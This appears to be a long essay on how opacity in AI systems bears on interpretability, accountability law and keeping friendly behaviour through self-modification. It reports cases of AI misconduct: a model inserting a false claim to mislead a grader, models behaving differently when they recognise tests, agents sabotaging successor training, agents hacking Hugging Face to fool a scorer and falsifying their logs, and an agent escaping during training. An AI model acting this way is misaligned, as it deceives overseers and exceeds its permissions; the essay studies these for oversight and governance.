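The rabbit in the couplet was present in the activations before it appeared in the text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for such concepts systematically. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For one text, calculus gives the effect that a small change in the activation would have on the model's final layer. The researchers average this effect over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, J. They then calculate

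word scores = W × (J × h)

where h is the activation and W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into words. The full method also rescales the numbers, but this does not affect the basic idea. The highest-scoring words serve as a description of the activation.

Averaging across texts separates what the model is generally disposed to put into words from what matters only in one text. Suppose a small change raises the score of "bug" by 4 in a text about software and by 2 in a text about gardening. The average of 3 reflects a general connection between that change and the word.

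When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it wrote only the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". In a model trained, like the one in the audit, to appease biased reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In another model, which tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

These concepts affect what the model does. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed all the concepts the lens detects, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it did worse on more complex reasoning. So the lens detects concepts that matter for complex reasoning, but it misses most of the model's processing. Apart from some extensions, the method detects only concepts that match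 a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

One use of this evidence is to find out whether a model behaves well in safety tests only because it has recognised them. Gurnee and colleagues found that activations sometimes contained concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, and that removing them could bring out malicious behaviour that the tests had missed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of the same recognition in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. They flagged a conversation if the explanation at any of 50 randomly chosen tokens treated it as a test:

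| Type of conversation | Share with signs that the model had recognised a test |
|---|---|
| Problems from SWE-bench Verified | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | less than 1% |

The model never mentioned a test in its written output on the destructive-actions evaluation. The method generally detected fewer signs that the model recognized a test when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as it should if it measures that recognition. But the percentages do not show how strongly the model represented its situation as a test. They can also be too low, since on one evaluation the model wrote about being tested more often than the method detected.

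Anthropic used these explanations in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. The system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, includes a task in which the model had instructions not to use macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to the program claiming that it had not. The explanations described the line as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's written output did not mention any such purpose.

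Another audit finding led to a repair after early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. This diagnosis doesn't depend on trusting the explanations, because the faulty examples can be read directly.

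### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it takes far less work than analysing activations and can be very informative. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age in a clinical setting. The more often a model's written reasoning referred to the bias, the more likely auditors who could only question the model were to find it. The correlation was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match.

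A model's written reasoning is only part of the evidence about how it reaches its answer. Pu and colleagues cite research in which models wrote plausible justifications for contradictory answers. If developers penalise a model for reasoning that looks bad, it may stop writing such reasoning but continue the bad actions. Even penalties that apply only to the final answer can change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model was less monitorable, meaning observers could learn less about its conduct from evidence such as its reasoning.

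The written reasoning is still useful. In one set of experiments that Pu and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to secretly sabotage the training of a successor while still doing well on their assigned task. Monitoring programs caught more of the sabotage when they could read the agents' reasoning, but they still missed some attacks. An admission in written reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but investigators should not stop looking just because they don't find one.

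### Explaining a system that has changed

Pu and colleagues hold that when a system changes itself, people must retest old explanations on the successor. In the three-feature example, further training might change what the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents from contracts to recipes. A reviewer using the old dictionary would still get a clear label for every activation, but some of the labels would be false.

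A successor may also acquire a concept that the old dictionary lacks. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI auditors investigate the model with the hidden aim. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about the invented study, but failed with one trained on other text. An interpretability tool made for an earlier version could miss a successor's new aim for the same reason.

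People may not have to start interpreting a system from scratch every time it changes. Anthropic's researchers usually train their natural-language tools on an early version of a model, and report that the tools seem to work well on related versions, though they have not studied this carefully. Pu and colleagues distinguish two tests that a reviewer could repeat on a successor system. One checks whether an explanation still helps an observer predict what the system will do. The other removes the cue that supposedly causes a behaviour and checks whether the behaviour goes away.

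When a system changes only the software around its language model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, an old feature dictionary still fits the model but explains less of the whole system than it used to. Pu and colleagues note that changes in a stored library of skills can alter behaviour even if the model stays the same, so a reviewer has to examine the memory and tools as well.

Retesting may be too slow for a fast-changing system. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage of training a tool to explain activations in natural language took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors. The finished tool writes about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining a 10,000-token record, which is about the practical limit, would produce five million tokens for a single layer. If a system retrained itself every night, reviewers could examine only a small sample of what each version did.

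Self-improvement could also make interpretability tools less reliable, even if the tools themselves stay the same. Suppose an update procedure rejects every version whose activations trigger a deception detector. It would keep the versions that are not deceptive, but also any deceptive ones that the detector misses. Over many rounds, these undetected versions could become more common, much as penalising signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning can remove the signs without stopping the misbehaviour. Reviewers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of the improvement process, so that the system does not adapt to them.

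### Using AI systems to interpret AI systems

People cannot read five million tokens about every conversation, so other AI systems will do much of the interpretation. They can already do some of it. One agent built by Bricken and colleagues held hundreds of conversations in parallel with test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI auditor examine five models together. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the test does not show that the same audit would catch a model that conceals its sabotage.

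An AI interpreter may itself be opaque. The program that turns activations into sentences is a large language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it is a black box and might infer more than the activation contains. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges tend to make similar errors, so a second AI may miss the interpreter's mistakes. They also warn that when a research agent runs the experiment, scores it and writes the report, a reviewer sees only the agent's account.

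As with a program that finds proofs, people do not have to understand the interpreter if they can check its output. They can compare a statement about the input with the original text, and test a prediction by changing the activation and running the model again. If the interpreter traces a fault to the training data, they can look for the faulty examples. They can also measure how often it finds the faults in models known to have them and how often it reports faults in harmless ones. To check the automatic grader used in the tests of Opus 4.6, two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with it on 97% of them.

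Statements that describe the model's internal state without predicting its behaviour are much harder to check, because there may be nothing to compare them with. The error in the rebuilt activation helps a little, because deleting a true statement from an explanation usually increases the error more than deleting a false one. But the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases, and the researchers could measure it only for statements about the input text, where they already knew which statements were true.

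If a system can modify itself, people also need to stop it from editing the interpreter, the test models and the original records, as they would with any other test. Outsiders also need access to check a company's conclusions. Anthropic has released code and trained tools for several open models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a copy of the model with the hidden aim. Other researchers can use these releases to test the methods, but not to check Anthropic's findings about its own unreleased weights.

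### A hundred thousand rules

An AI built from explicit rules might still be hard to understand, even though nobody would have to decode the rules themselves. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote MIRI's 2013 survey of transparency, was not sure that 100,000 rules would be any clearer than a network of 100,000 nodes. That many rules form about five billion pairs, and any pair might interact.

The network in Muehlhauser's comparison was a Bayesian network, in which each node stands for something that may be true or false and the links carry probabilities. He pointed out that people can at least query such a network for its probabilities on a topic, which they cannot necessarily do with the rules. For example, a doctor could ask how likely pneumonia is in a patient with a fever and a cough, and the network would calculate the answer from probabilities she can inspect. He added that even a Bayesian network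 is no clearer than a large neural network if its nodes match no human concept.

Researchers can now train a language model, known as an activation oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what language a text is in. The oracle's answers are guesses and don't follow directly from the model being studied. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built some of these oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%, and one oracle confidently gave an irrelevant reason for an answer about electronic locks.

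Muehlhauser also asked how much a system's transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the tools used to inspect it. The work on Claude suggests that the tools matter a great deal, because researchers found the faulty translations and the concealed macro in models far larger than any network he could have examined in 2013. Tools that give guarantees have not kept up. Pu and colleagues cite a proof that a network performs its task to a certain standard, based on its internal mechanism, but that network was a small, simplified version of today's language models.

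## Who can be held to account for an opaque system

People harmed by an AI system need someone to answer for it, but only some of the answers they need require knowing how the network works internally. Whether Barrat's second claim holds, that every increase in opacity weakens accountability, therefore depends on which parts of accountability require that knowledge.

The political scientist Mark Bovens calls the party that must explain its conduct the actor, and those who can judge it the forum. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, apply his terms to machine learning, where the forum might be a court, a regulator or a journalist. In practice, the forum has to take up to five steps:

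1. Identify the person or organisation that must answer.
2. Obtain an account of what happened and why.
3. Judge the account against a standard.
4. Impose consequences.
5. See that somebody corrects the fault.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that examines photographs of moles for skin cancer and is right 94% of the time, much like a hypothetical system that Cooper and colleagues discuss. The program clears a mole that turns out to be a melanoma, and nobody can say why it did. The patient still knows which hospital treated her, the hospital knows which company sold it the program, and a court can make either the hospital or the company pay. Opacity causes trouble at the second and third steps, when she asks why the program cleared her mole and whether a careful company would have prevented the mistake, and at the fifth, when engineers try to stop the mistake from recurring.

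*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) sets two conditions for accountability. First, the parties must broadly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standards. Second, those who owe the account must be able to give it. Opacity threatens the second condition. The first can fail even when everyone understands the system, for instance if people disagree about whether a lender's program may reproduce existing inequalities.

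### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers were making it easier for people to avoid answering for harm. She described four barriers to accountability, and in 2022 she, Cooper and other co-authors reconsidered them for machine learning.

She called the first "many hands". One team collects the photographs of moles, another labels them, a third adapts a network that a large technology company trained, and the hospital decides how suspicious a mole must look before a doctor sees it. Any of them may have contributed to the mistake. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem, although it gets harder when the components also had many makers.

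Self-modification increases the number of people who might be responsible when a system causes harm. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment with a contaminated benchmark, Hyperagents passed on a standing instruction to skip a security check on websites. Pu and colleagues report that later versions then wrote insecure code for harmless tasks. If such code exposed customers' data, the blame might lie with whoever contaminated the benchmark, whoever ran the improvement process or whoever used the resulting system. The instruction is easy to understand, so it would be hard to assign blame even if the whole system were perfectly readable.

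The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards that are nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because some errors are unavoidable. A company whose program is right 94% of the time can say that it expected 60 mistakes in every 1,000 patients and that this patient was unlucky. If the program is opaque, nobody can show that the error in her case was avoidable.

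An auditor may still be able to challenge the excuse without examining the inside of the network. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have dark skin, and 40 of the 60 mistakes concern them. The program's error rate is then 40% for these patients and about 2% for everyone else. The auditor can ask why the company tested the program on so few people with dark skin, or why it released the program if it knew about the difference.

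Nissenbaum's third barrier to accountability is using the computer as a scapegoat. She compares this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which plays a part in the death but has no intentions. Developers can also blame chance. Cooper and colleagues cite a finding that the order of the training examples can noticeably affect how well a network detects tumours. Even if the order was random, people chose which of the resulting networks to release.

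The last barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong property rights in their software while disclaiming responsibility for it in their terms of service, and some cite trade secrets to refuse access to independent auditors. Better interpretability tools wouldn't remove this barrier, because it has little to do with how hard a system is to understand.

Cooper and colleagues trace the barriers to how companies produce software and institutions adopt it, and write that they are not necessarily essential to software itself. Opacity clearly strengthens the excuse about bugs and can make the other barriers worse. This supports the weaker reading of Barrat's claim, that opacity makes accountability harder, all else being equal.

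### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum mostly had in mind people who were to blame but avoided admitting it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with learning machines there may be nobody to blame. He reasoned that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behavior only if that person knew enough about the machine and had enough control over it. If a machine keeps learning after it is sold, neither its maker nor its operator can foresee what it will do. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

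Whether the maker can be held to account depends largely on what it has to foresee. The company that sells the mole program could not have predicted that the program would clear this mole, but it knew that the program would sometimes miss cancers. Similarly, a dog's owner cannot say whom the dog will bite but knows that dogs bite. Lechterman notes that on Nissenbaum's view a person can be accountable for harm caused by a pet or a technological artifact without being responsible for it.

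Many legal systems make the same distinction through strict liability, which requires a defendant to compensate the victim even if nobody proves carelessness. American courts sometimes test for carelessness by asking whether

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose that for £30,000 a year the company could have a dermatologist check doubtful photographs, and that this would prevent one missed cancer every two years, at £100,000 each. The expected saving is 0.5 × £100,000, or £50,000 a year, so leaving out the check was careless. But the patient has to know that such a check was possible and show that it would have helped, which is difficult if nobody can tell which photographs the program finds doubtful. Under strict liability the company pays £100,000 for every missed cancer and has its own reason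 to look for the precaution.

Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms that have many contributors, and would place it on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. They also distinguish liability from accountability, because a company can compensate a victim without answering for what it did. The patient might receive her £100,000 and never learn whether the company had ignored a warning.

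In some cases money is a poor substitute for an explanation because the person is owed a reason. A judge who relies on a program to set a prison sentence must be able to justify that sentence to the prisoner. "The program is usually right" does not explain why this person should serve eight years. Lechterman suggests that restricting the use of AI may be wiser than demanding explanations from it where an exact explanation is essential to justifying a decision. Opacity blocks accountability in these cases, and the remedy is to keep opaque programs out of such decisions.

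### Kroll's reply

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) objects to the idea that software can be too opaque for anyone to be held accountable for it. He calls it a category error to focus on a tool's mechanics when responsibility lies with the people who build and use it. Someone decided that the tool was adequate for its purpose and must have had reasons, good or bad, which others can demand to hear.

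The patient's lawyer could ask the hospital who set the requirements for the mole program, what alternatives the hospital considered and why it rejected them. She could also ask how it knew that the program met the requirements, and whether the tests included patients like her client. Kroll points out that engineers in safety-critical fields already prepare an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. If the hospital has no such document, people can see that something is wrong without understanding the network. Kroll describes using inadequate technology in this way as malpractice.

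This also answers part of Matthias's argument. Doctors cannot foresee the outcome of every treatment, as Kroll observes, yet the law holds them to a standard of care. They meet it if they act reasonably on what they know and take the trouble to find out.

Kroll overstates the case when he treats inscrutability as always a choice. The hospital may have good reasons for trusting the program and still not know why it cleared this mole. His argument also works best for tools with a definite purpose. The maker of a general language model cannot have judged it fit for each of the thousands of uses customers will find, so much of the duty to justify its use passes to those customers, who know less about it. Kroll himself stresses that making the necessary data available is not enough, because a system can remain effectively opaque if the authorities fail to act on them.

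### When the system changes after release

A judgement that a program is fit for use applies to the version people tested. Suppose the mole program retrains itself every night on the day's photographs, and the hospital tested it in January. Then nobody tested the version that cleared the patient's mole in March.

Kroll recommends regular measurement to catch changes in the world that undermine a system's assumptions, and the hospital could use it to catch changes in the program too. But if the hospital tests each new version on 500 new photographs with known diagnoses, chance alone will typically move the measured accuracy up or down by about one percentage point, so a real fall from 94% to 92% would often go unnoticed. Finding 500 new photographs every night might also be impossible.

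Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that developers may replace a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing it. They add that if a system can rewrite its program while it operates, people may be unable to establish afterwards exactly which code was running. Even a factual account would then be hard to obtain. But a protected lineage record would usually show which version was in use, and Kroll argues that whether a system's behaviour can be reproduced depends on how it is designed. A company that lets its product rewrite itself and keeps no copies can be asked to justify that decision.

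Kroll's reply can therefore still apply to a self-modifying system if the questions concern the process of change. Somebody allowed the program to retrain every night, set the limits on what it could alter and chose the tests that each version had to pass. The hospital can explain those choices as long as the limits are definite. The more open-ended the changes are, the closer its explanation comes to saying that it trusted the system to improve itself. Kroll warns that even for ordinary software, approval and review suffer when a product and its specification both keep changing.

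### Laws that do not require an explanation

The European Union has partly answered Matthias with its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for certain harms caused by defective products, without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so no court rulings yet show how well it works.

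The directive also makes it easier for the patient to prove her case. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of updates. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the program was defective. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that what she cannot prove is at least likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. The preamble adds that she does not have to explain how the AI system works.

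These rules count against the stronger reading of Barrat's claim, that accountability falls even after lawmakers respond. A product that is hard to understand may now be easier to sue over, because that difficulty helps trigger the presumption.

A manufacturer could still escape liability under the directive if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The test is what science could have found, so a company cannot rely on its own failure to look. The defence should become harder to use as interpretability and testing improve. The directive compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so it does not help someone refused a loan by an opaque program or a company that has suffered an attack.

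The EU's AI Act covers some of those loan decisions. For certain important decisions, it gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Logs can show which version ran and what input it received, which helps with the second step, but they can't show why a network produced a particular answer.

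The AI Act and American medical regulation both let companies describe changes to a system before making them. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system that goes on learning can set out planned changes in its first assessment. Those changes then need no new assessment, but an unplanned change needs one if it affects the system's compliance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows something similar through a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes the modifications it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

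For example, the company behind the mole program might get approval to retrain it on photographs from new cameras, as long as the program still finds at least 95% of the melanomas in a protected set of test cases. The plan would not let the program diagnose rashes. Nobody has to understand the retrained network, because the company has agreed in advance what may change and what test result would make the company stop.

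Approving a plan for future changes works when people can describe those changes beforehand. The Darwin Gödel Machine invented features that its makers had not listed, and a plan that allowed any change with a higher score would have let through the agent that disabled its own test. Regulators could treat each such version as a new product, which would preserve accountability but lose most of the speed. If they approved an open-ended plan to avoid the delay, they would give up much of their power to judge what the system had become.

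### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 tested the steps in practice. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to.

OpenAI then allowed three outside researchers to investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings from over a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and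 files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The records also pointed to an ordinary human error. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended, and these agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. So the investigators could reconstruct much of what happened, and some of the conditions that led to it, without explaining how the networks worked.

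The reasons for the attack are less certain. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and believed the attack was meant to obtain benchmark materials, including reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the scoring program worked in order to fool it. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence, but a model's written reasoning does not fully explain how it reaches its actions.

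Some of the records were unreliable. The agents wrongly concluded that the scoring program would check how they got their answers, so they looked for ways to falsify the log of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained false entries, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale. Logging duties such as those in the AI Act are much less useful if the system can write to its own log.

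The investigation's terms also limited it. Earlier incidents, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs were out of scope, and OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment, state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they point out. One reader was not satisfied and commented under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong that investigators should have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American plane crashes. A law could grant such access without making the agents easier to understand.

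It was comparatively easy to identify who must answer, because OpenAI had run all the agents. In August, OpenAI published its own account, in which it called the attack a "warning shot" and said it had involved several models, primarily an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 10 September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. He sent 16 questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

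California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, making much the same argument as Kroll. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight, in a flawed environment they could exploit. He does not need to show why any particular agent joined in. The court has not yet tested these allegations, and OpenAI may reply that nobody could have expected hundreds of isolated agents to organise themselves.

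Bonta is asking for an injunction and for penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of two OpenAI entities. His office describes at least 80 cyber incidents. If the court counted each incident as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more. But if the consequences prove too weak, it will be because the penalties were too small, not because the agents were opaque.

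Disclosure has been another weakness. Hugging Face announced the July break-in itself, six weeks before OpenAI published its account. Outsiders who don't notice an incident depend on the developer to tell them. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. If the allegation is true, the public could not ask OpenAI to account for the other incidents because it did not know about them. The law can reduce this kind of secrecy by requiring companies to report incidents promptly.

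Opacity has made the most difference in correcting the fault. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In the meantime, OpenAI could isolate its agents better and restrict their internet access without knowing what had gone wrong in their training. These measures may not have been enough. The complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during a training run, which continued for two more hours before people intervened.

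### Identifying one agent among many copies

All the agents in the Hugging Face attack belonged to one company. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a harder case. In 2030 a user lets an AI assistant improve her home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult agents based on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI tells her that her network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that approved the connection.

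Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI system's action to the person or organisation behind it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification tells one AI agent from another, so that a penalty falls on the agent whose goals led to the harm. They argue that the law will need both, because people will not be able to supervise everything their agents do, and a capable agent might avoid breaking the law if it would lose resources it needs as a result.

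The Hugging Face attack shows how difficult thick identification could be. The agents ran on several models. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed the work on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received tasks traceable to it. The runs of all the main coordinators they had identified were over by the morning of 12 July, so there was no longer a running agent to penalise. OpenAI could still correct the fault by retraining or withdrawing the underlying models, but this would not punish a culprit.

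Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company owned by people and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every official act would need a digital certificate linking it to the A-corp and its human owners. The AI managers would have an incentive to protect the company's money and computing power, so they would give authority only to agents that shared their goals. A-corps that chose their agents badly would run out of resources. Over time, the surviving A-corps should behave like single agents with stable aims, and the threat of damages should influence them as it influences ordinary firms.

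The company would remain the same legal person while the AI systems inside it changed, just as a firm stays liable for an old debt after its staff have left. This is a sensible way to keep one party answerable for a self-modifying system. The rest of the proposal is more speculative. The managers would have to find out whether other agents shared their goals, which is the same problem people face when auditing opaque models. A certificate is useful for contracts, but an agent has no reason to present one during a break-in, so investigators would still have to trace the computers it used. Owners could also give an A-corp too little money to compensate its victims, unless the law required enough capital or insurance to cover the harm.

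## Whether friendly behaviour can be specified and preserved in an opaque system

Courts and regulators mostly act after an AI system has done harm, whereas Barrat's third claim is about preventing harm. He held that every increase in opacity weakens people's ability to program a system to be friendly. But making a system friendly involves four tasks, and opacity makes some of them much harder than others.

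Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to answer complaints and give refunds fairly. The shop has to:

1. State the behaviour it wants, for example by writing down when a customer should get a refund.
2. Instil that behaviour in the agent.
3. Preserve it when the agent learns from experience or changes its own tools.
4. Check that the agent still has it.

The first task hardly depends on how the agent works. A fair refund policy is just as hard to write for human staff, because the hard part is deciding what is fair. Opacity starts to matter with the second task, because a programmer can type a rule into conventional code but can only train a neural network and see what it does. Opacity affects the third and fourth tasks most. If nobody can find the policy inside the agent, engineers can't inspect it to see whether last night's update changed it.

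### Yudkowsky's case against opaque methods

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky argued that evolution is an unsafe way to build AI. He imagined breeding AIs by random mutation and selecting them for skill at chess. This process would not protect friendliness, because selection would favour a mutation that removed it and slightly improved the AI's chess. The AI would also lose its original reason for wanting to win. It might start out wanting to win only as a means to something else, but an AI that simply wanted to win would play just as well, and evolution would settle on that simpler goal.

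The breeders could add tests of friendliness, and Yudkowsky accepted that this might work for a while if the tests covered a good range of situations. But he doubted that any set of tests could be as varied as the real world, and he expected blind evolution to eventually remove whatever the tests left out.

He preferred an AI that modifies itself deliberately. It would have a description of its important features and the purpose of each, so it could predict whether a change would damage them. For example, an agent whose description stated that its refund policy existed to treat customers fairly could reject an edit that made refunds faster by ignoring the customer's evidence.

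In an essay on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2008) extended the objection to neural networks. As he conceived it, Friendly AI must keep exactly the same target through many cycles of recursive self-improvement. He thought evolutionary programming unsuited to this because the code it produces usually does what people asked in the situations they tested, but may also do something else. He objected that neural networks were opaque and that their developers had not been thinking about friendliness. He also denied that anyone could add friendliness to a finished design as a separate module. He feared that researchers would perfect a set of powerful techniques that could produce only unfriendly AI, and would have to redo decades of work to build a friendly one.

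The most capable AI systems are now neural networks, so the field has taken the route Yudkowsky warned against. Whether this is as bad as he feared depends largely on whether a system's target has to be preserved exactly. He demanded this because he expected AI to improve far beyond the human level and thought it prudent to assume that people could not constrain it by force. A small error in such a system's target might be permanent. But people can tolerate small errors as long as they keep finding them and can still stop and repair the system.

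Colin Allen, replying to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), complained that the advice to choose the right target and a suitable method was like telling an investor to buy low and sell high. He wrote that engineers never start with only a target; they test and refine designs they have inherited, and no one can be sure that this will produce the best result. This fairly describes how developers now try to make language models behave well.

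### Written specifications and training

Developers describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both cover, among many other things, whose instructions the model should follow when instructions conflict. In a common form of training, the model writes several answers to the same request, a person or another model judges which fits the document best, and the training program adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely.

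The specification is therefore public and readable, but its effect on the weights is opaque. Errors can arise because the document specifies the wrong behaviour, or because the judge rewards behaviour that the document does not specify. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds only for faulty goods, but the judge tends to give higher scores to answers that quote the policy politely. The agent might learn to quote the policy and then refund everybody.

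Bill Hibbard, one of Yudkowsky's critics, proposed a similar arrangement in 2004. According to a note in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a system would first learn to recognise human happiness from people's expressions of agreement, and the happiness it recognised would then reinforce its actions. Today's reward models do much the same job as Hibbard's first stage and have the same weakness. If the first stage learns a false sign of happiness, the second will train the AI to produce that sign.

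Yudkowsky distinguished between "philosophical failure", which is choosing the wrong target, and "technical failure", which is wrongly assuming that a system will work in situations where nobody has tested it. Publishing a specification helps with philosophical failure, since anyone can read it and object, but does little about technical failure.

### How long a target survives

Yudkowsky's demand for exactness is easier to understand with some arithmetic. Suppose each modification has a 1% chance of corrupting the target without anyone noticing, and that the chances are independent. The probability that the target survives 100 modifications is

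0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or about 37%.

Now suppose that people check every modification, and that their checks catch and reverse 90% of the corruptions. Only one modification in 1,000 then does lasting damage, and the probability of survival is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, or about 90%.

So even very imperfect checks can make up for a very inexact method of modification, but they help less as the number of modifications grows. After 1,000 modifications, the probability of survival is back to about 37%. To keep the same probability of survival, a system that changes itself ten times as often needs checks that are a tenth as likely to miss each corruption.

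The obvious remedy is a second check. If it also catches 90% of corruptions, and its misses have nothing to do with those of the first, only 1% of corruptions get past both. But suppose that 5% of corruptions are of a kind that every available check misses. The last row of this table shows the best that people could then achieve, however many checks they added:

| Checks | Target survives 100 modifications | Target survives 1,000 modifications |
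|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| One, catching 90% of corruptions | 90% | 37% |
| Two, each catching 90% independently | 99% | 90% |
| Any number, all missing the same 5% | at most 95% | at most 61% |

Several checks can miss the same problem if they all rely on an incomplete specification, if the same AI model runs them all, or if the system behaves well whenever it recognises a test. A third or fourth check of the same kind would then increase confidence without making the system much safer.

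In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed using two checks to catch harmful changes to a self-improving AI. The first would use a tenth of the available computing power and should be good enough by itself. The second would use all of it. If a harmful change got past the first check, the operators should treat this as a mock catastrophe and abandon the method, even if the second check caught the change. He reasoned that about a thousand harmful changes would get past the first check alone before one got past both, so the operators would have plenty of warning.

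This is a good rule for failures that differ only in how hard they are to find. It gives no warning of a failure that neither check is designed to detect, because the system would pass both. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger when AI agents research how to make their successors safe. If people and agents both miss a critical error, the developers will be confident that the next system is aligned, meaning that it acts as they intend, when it is not.

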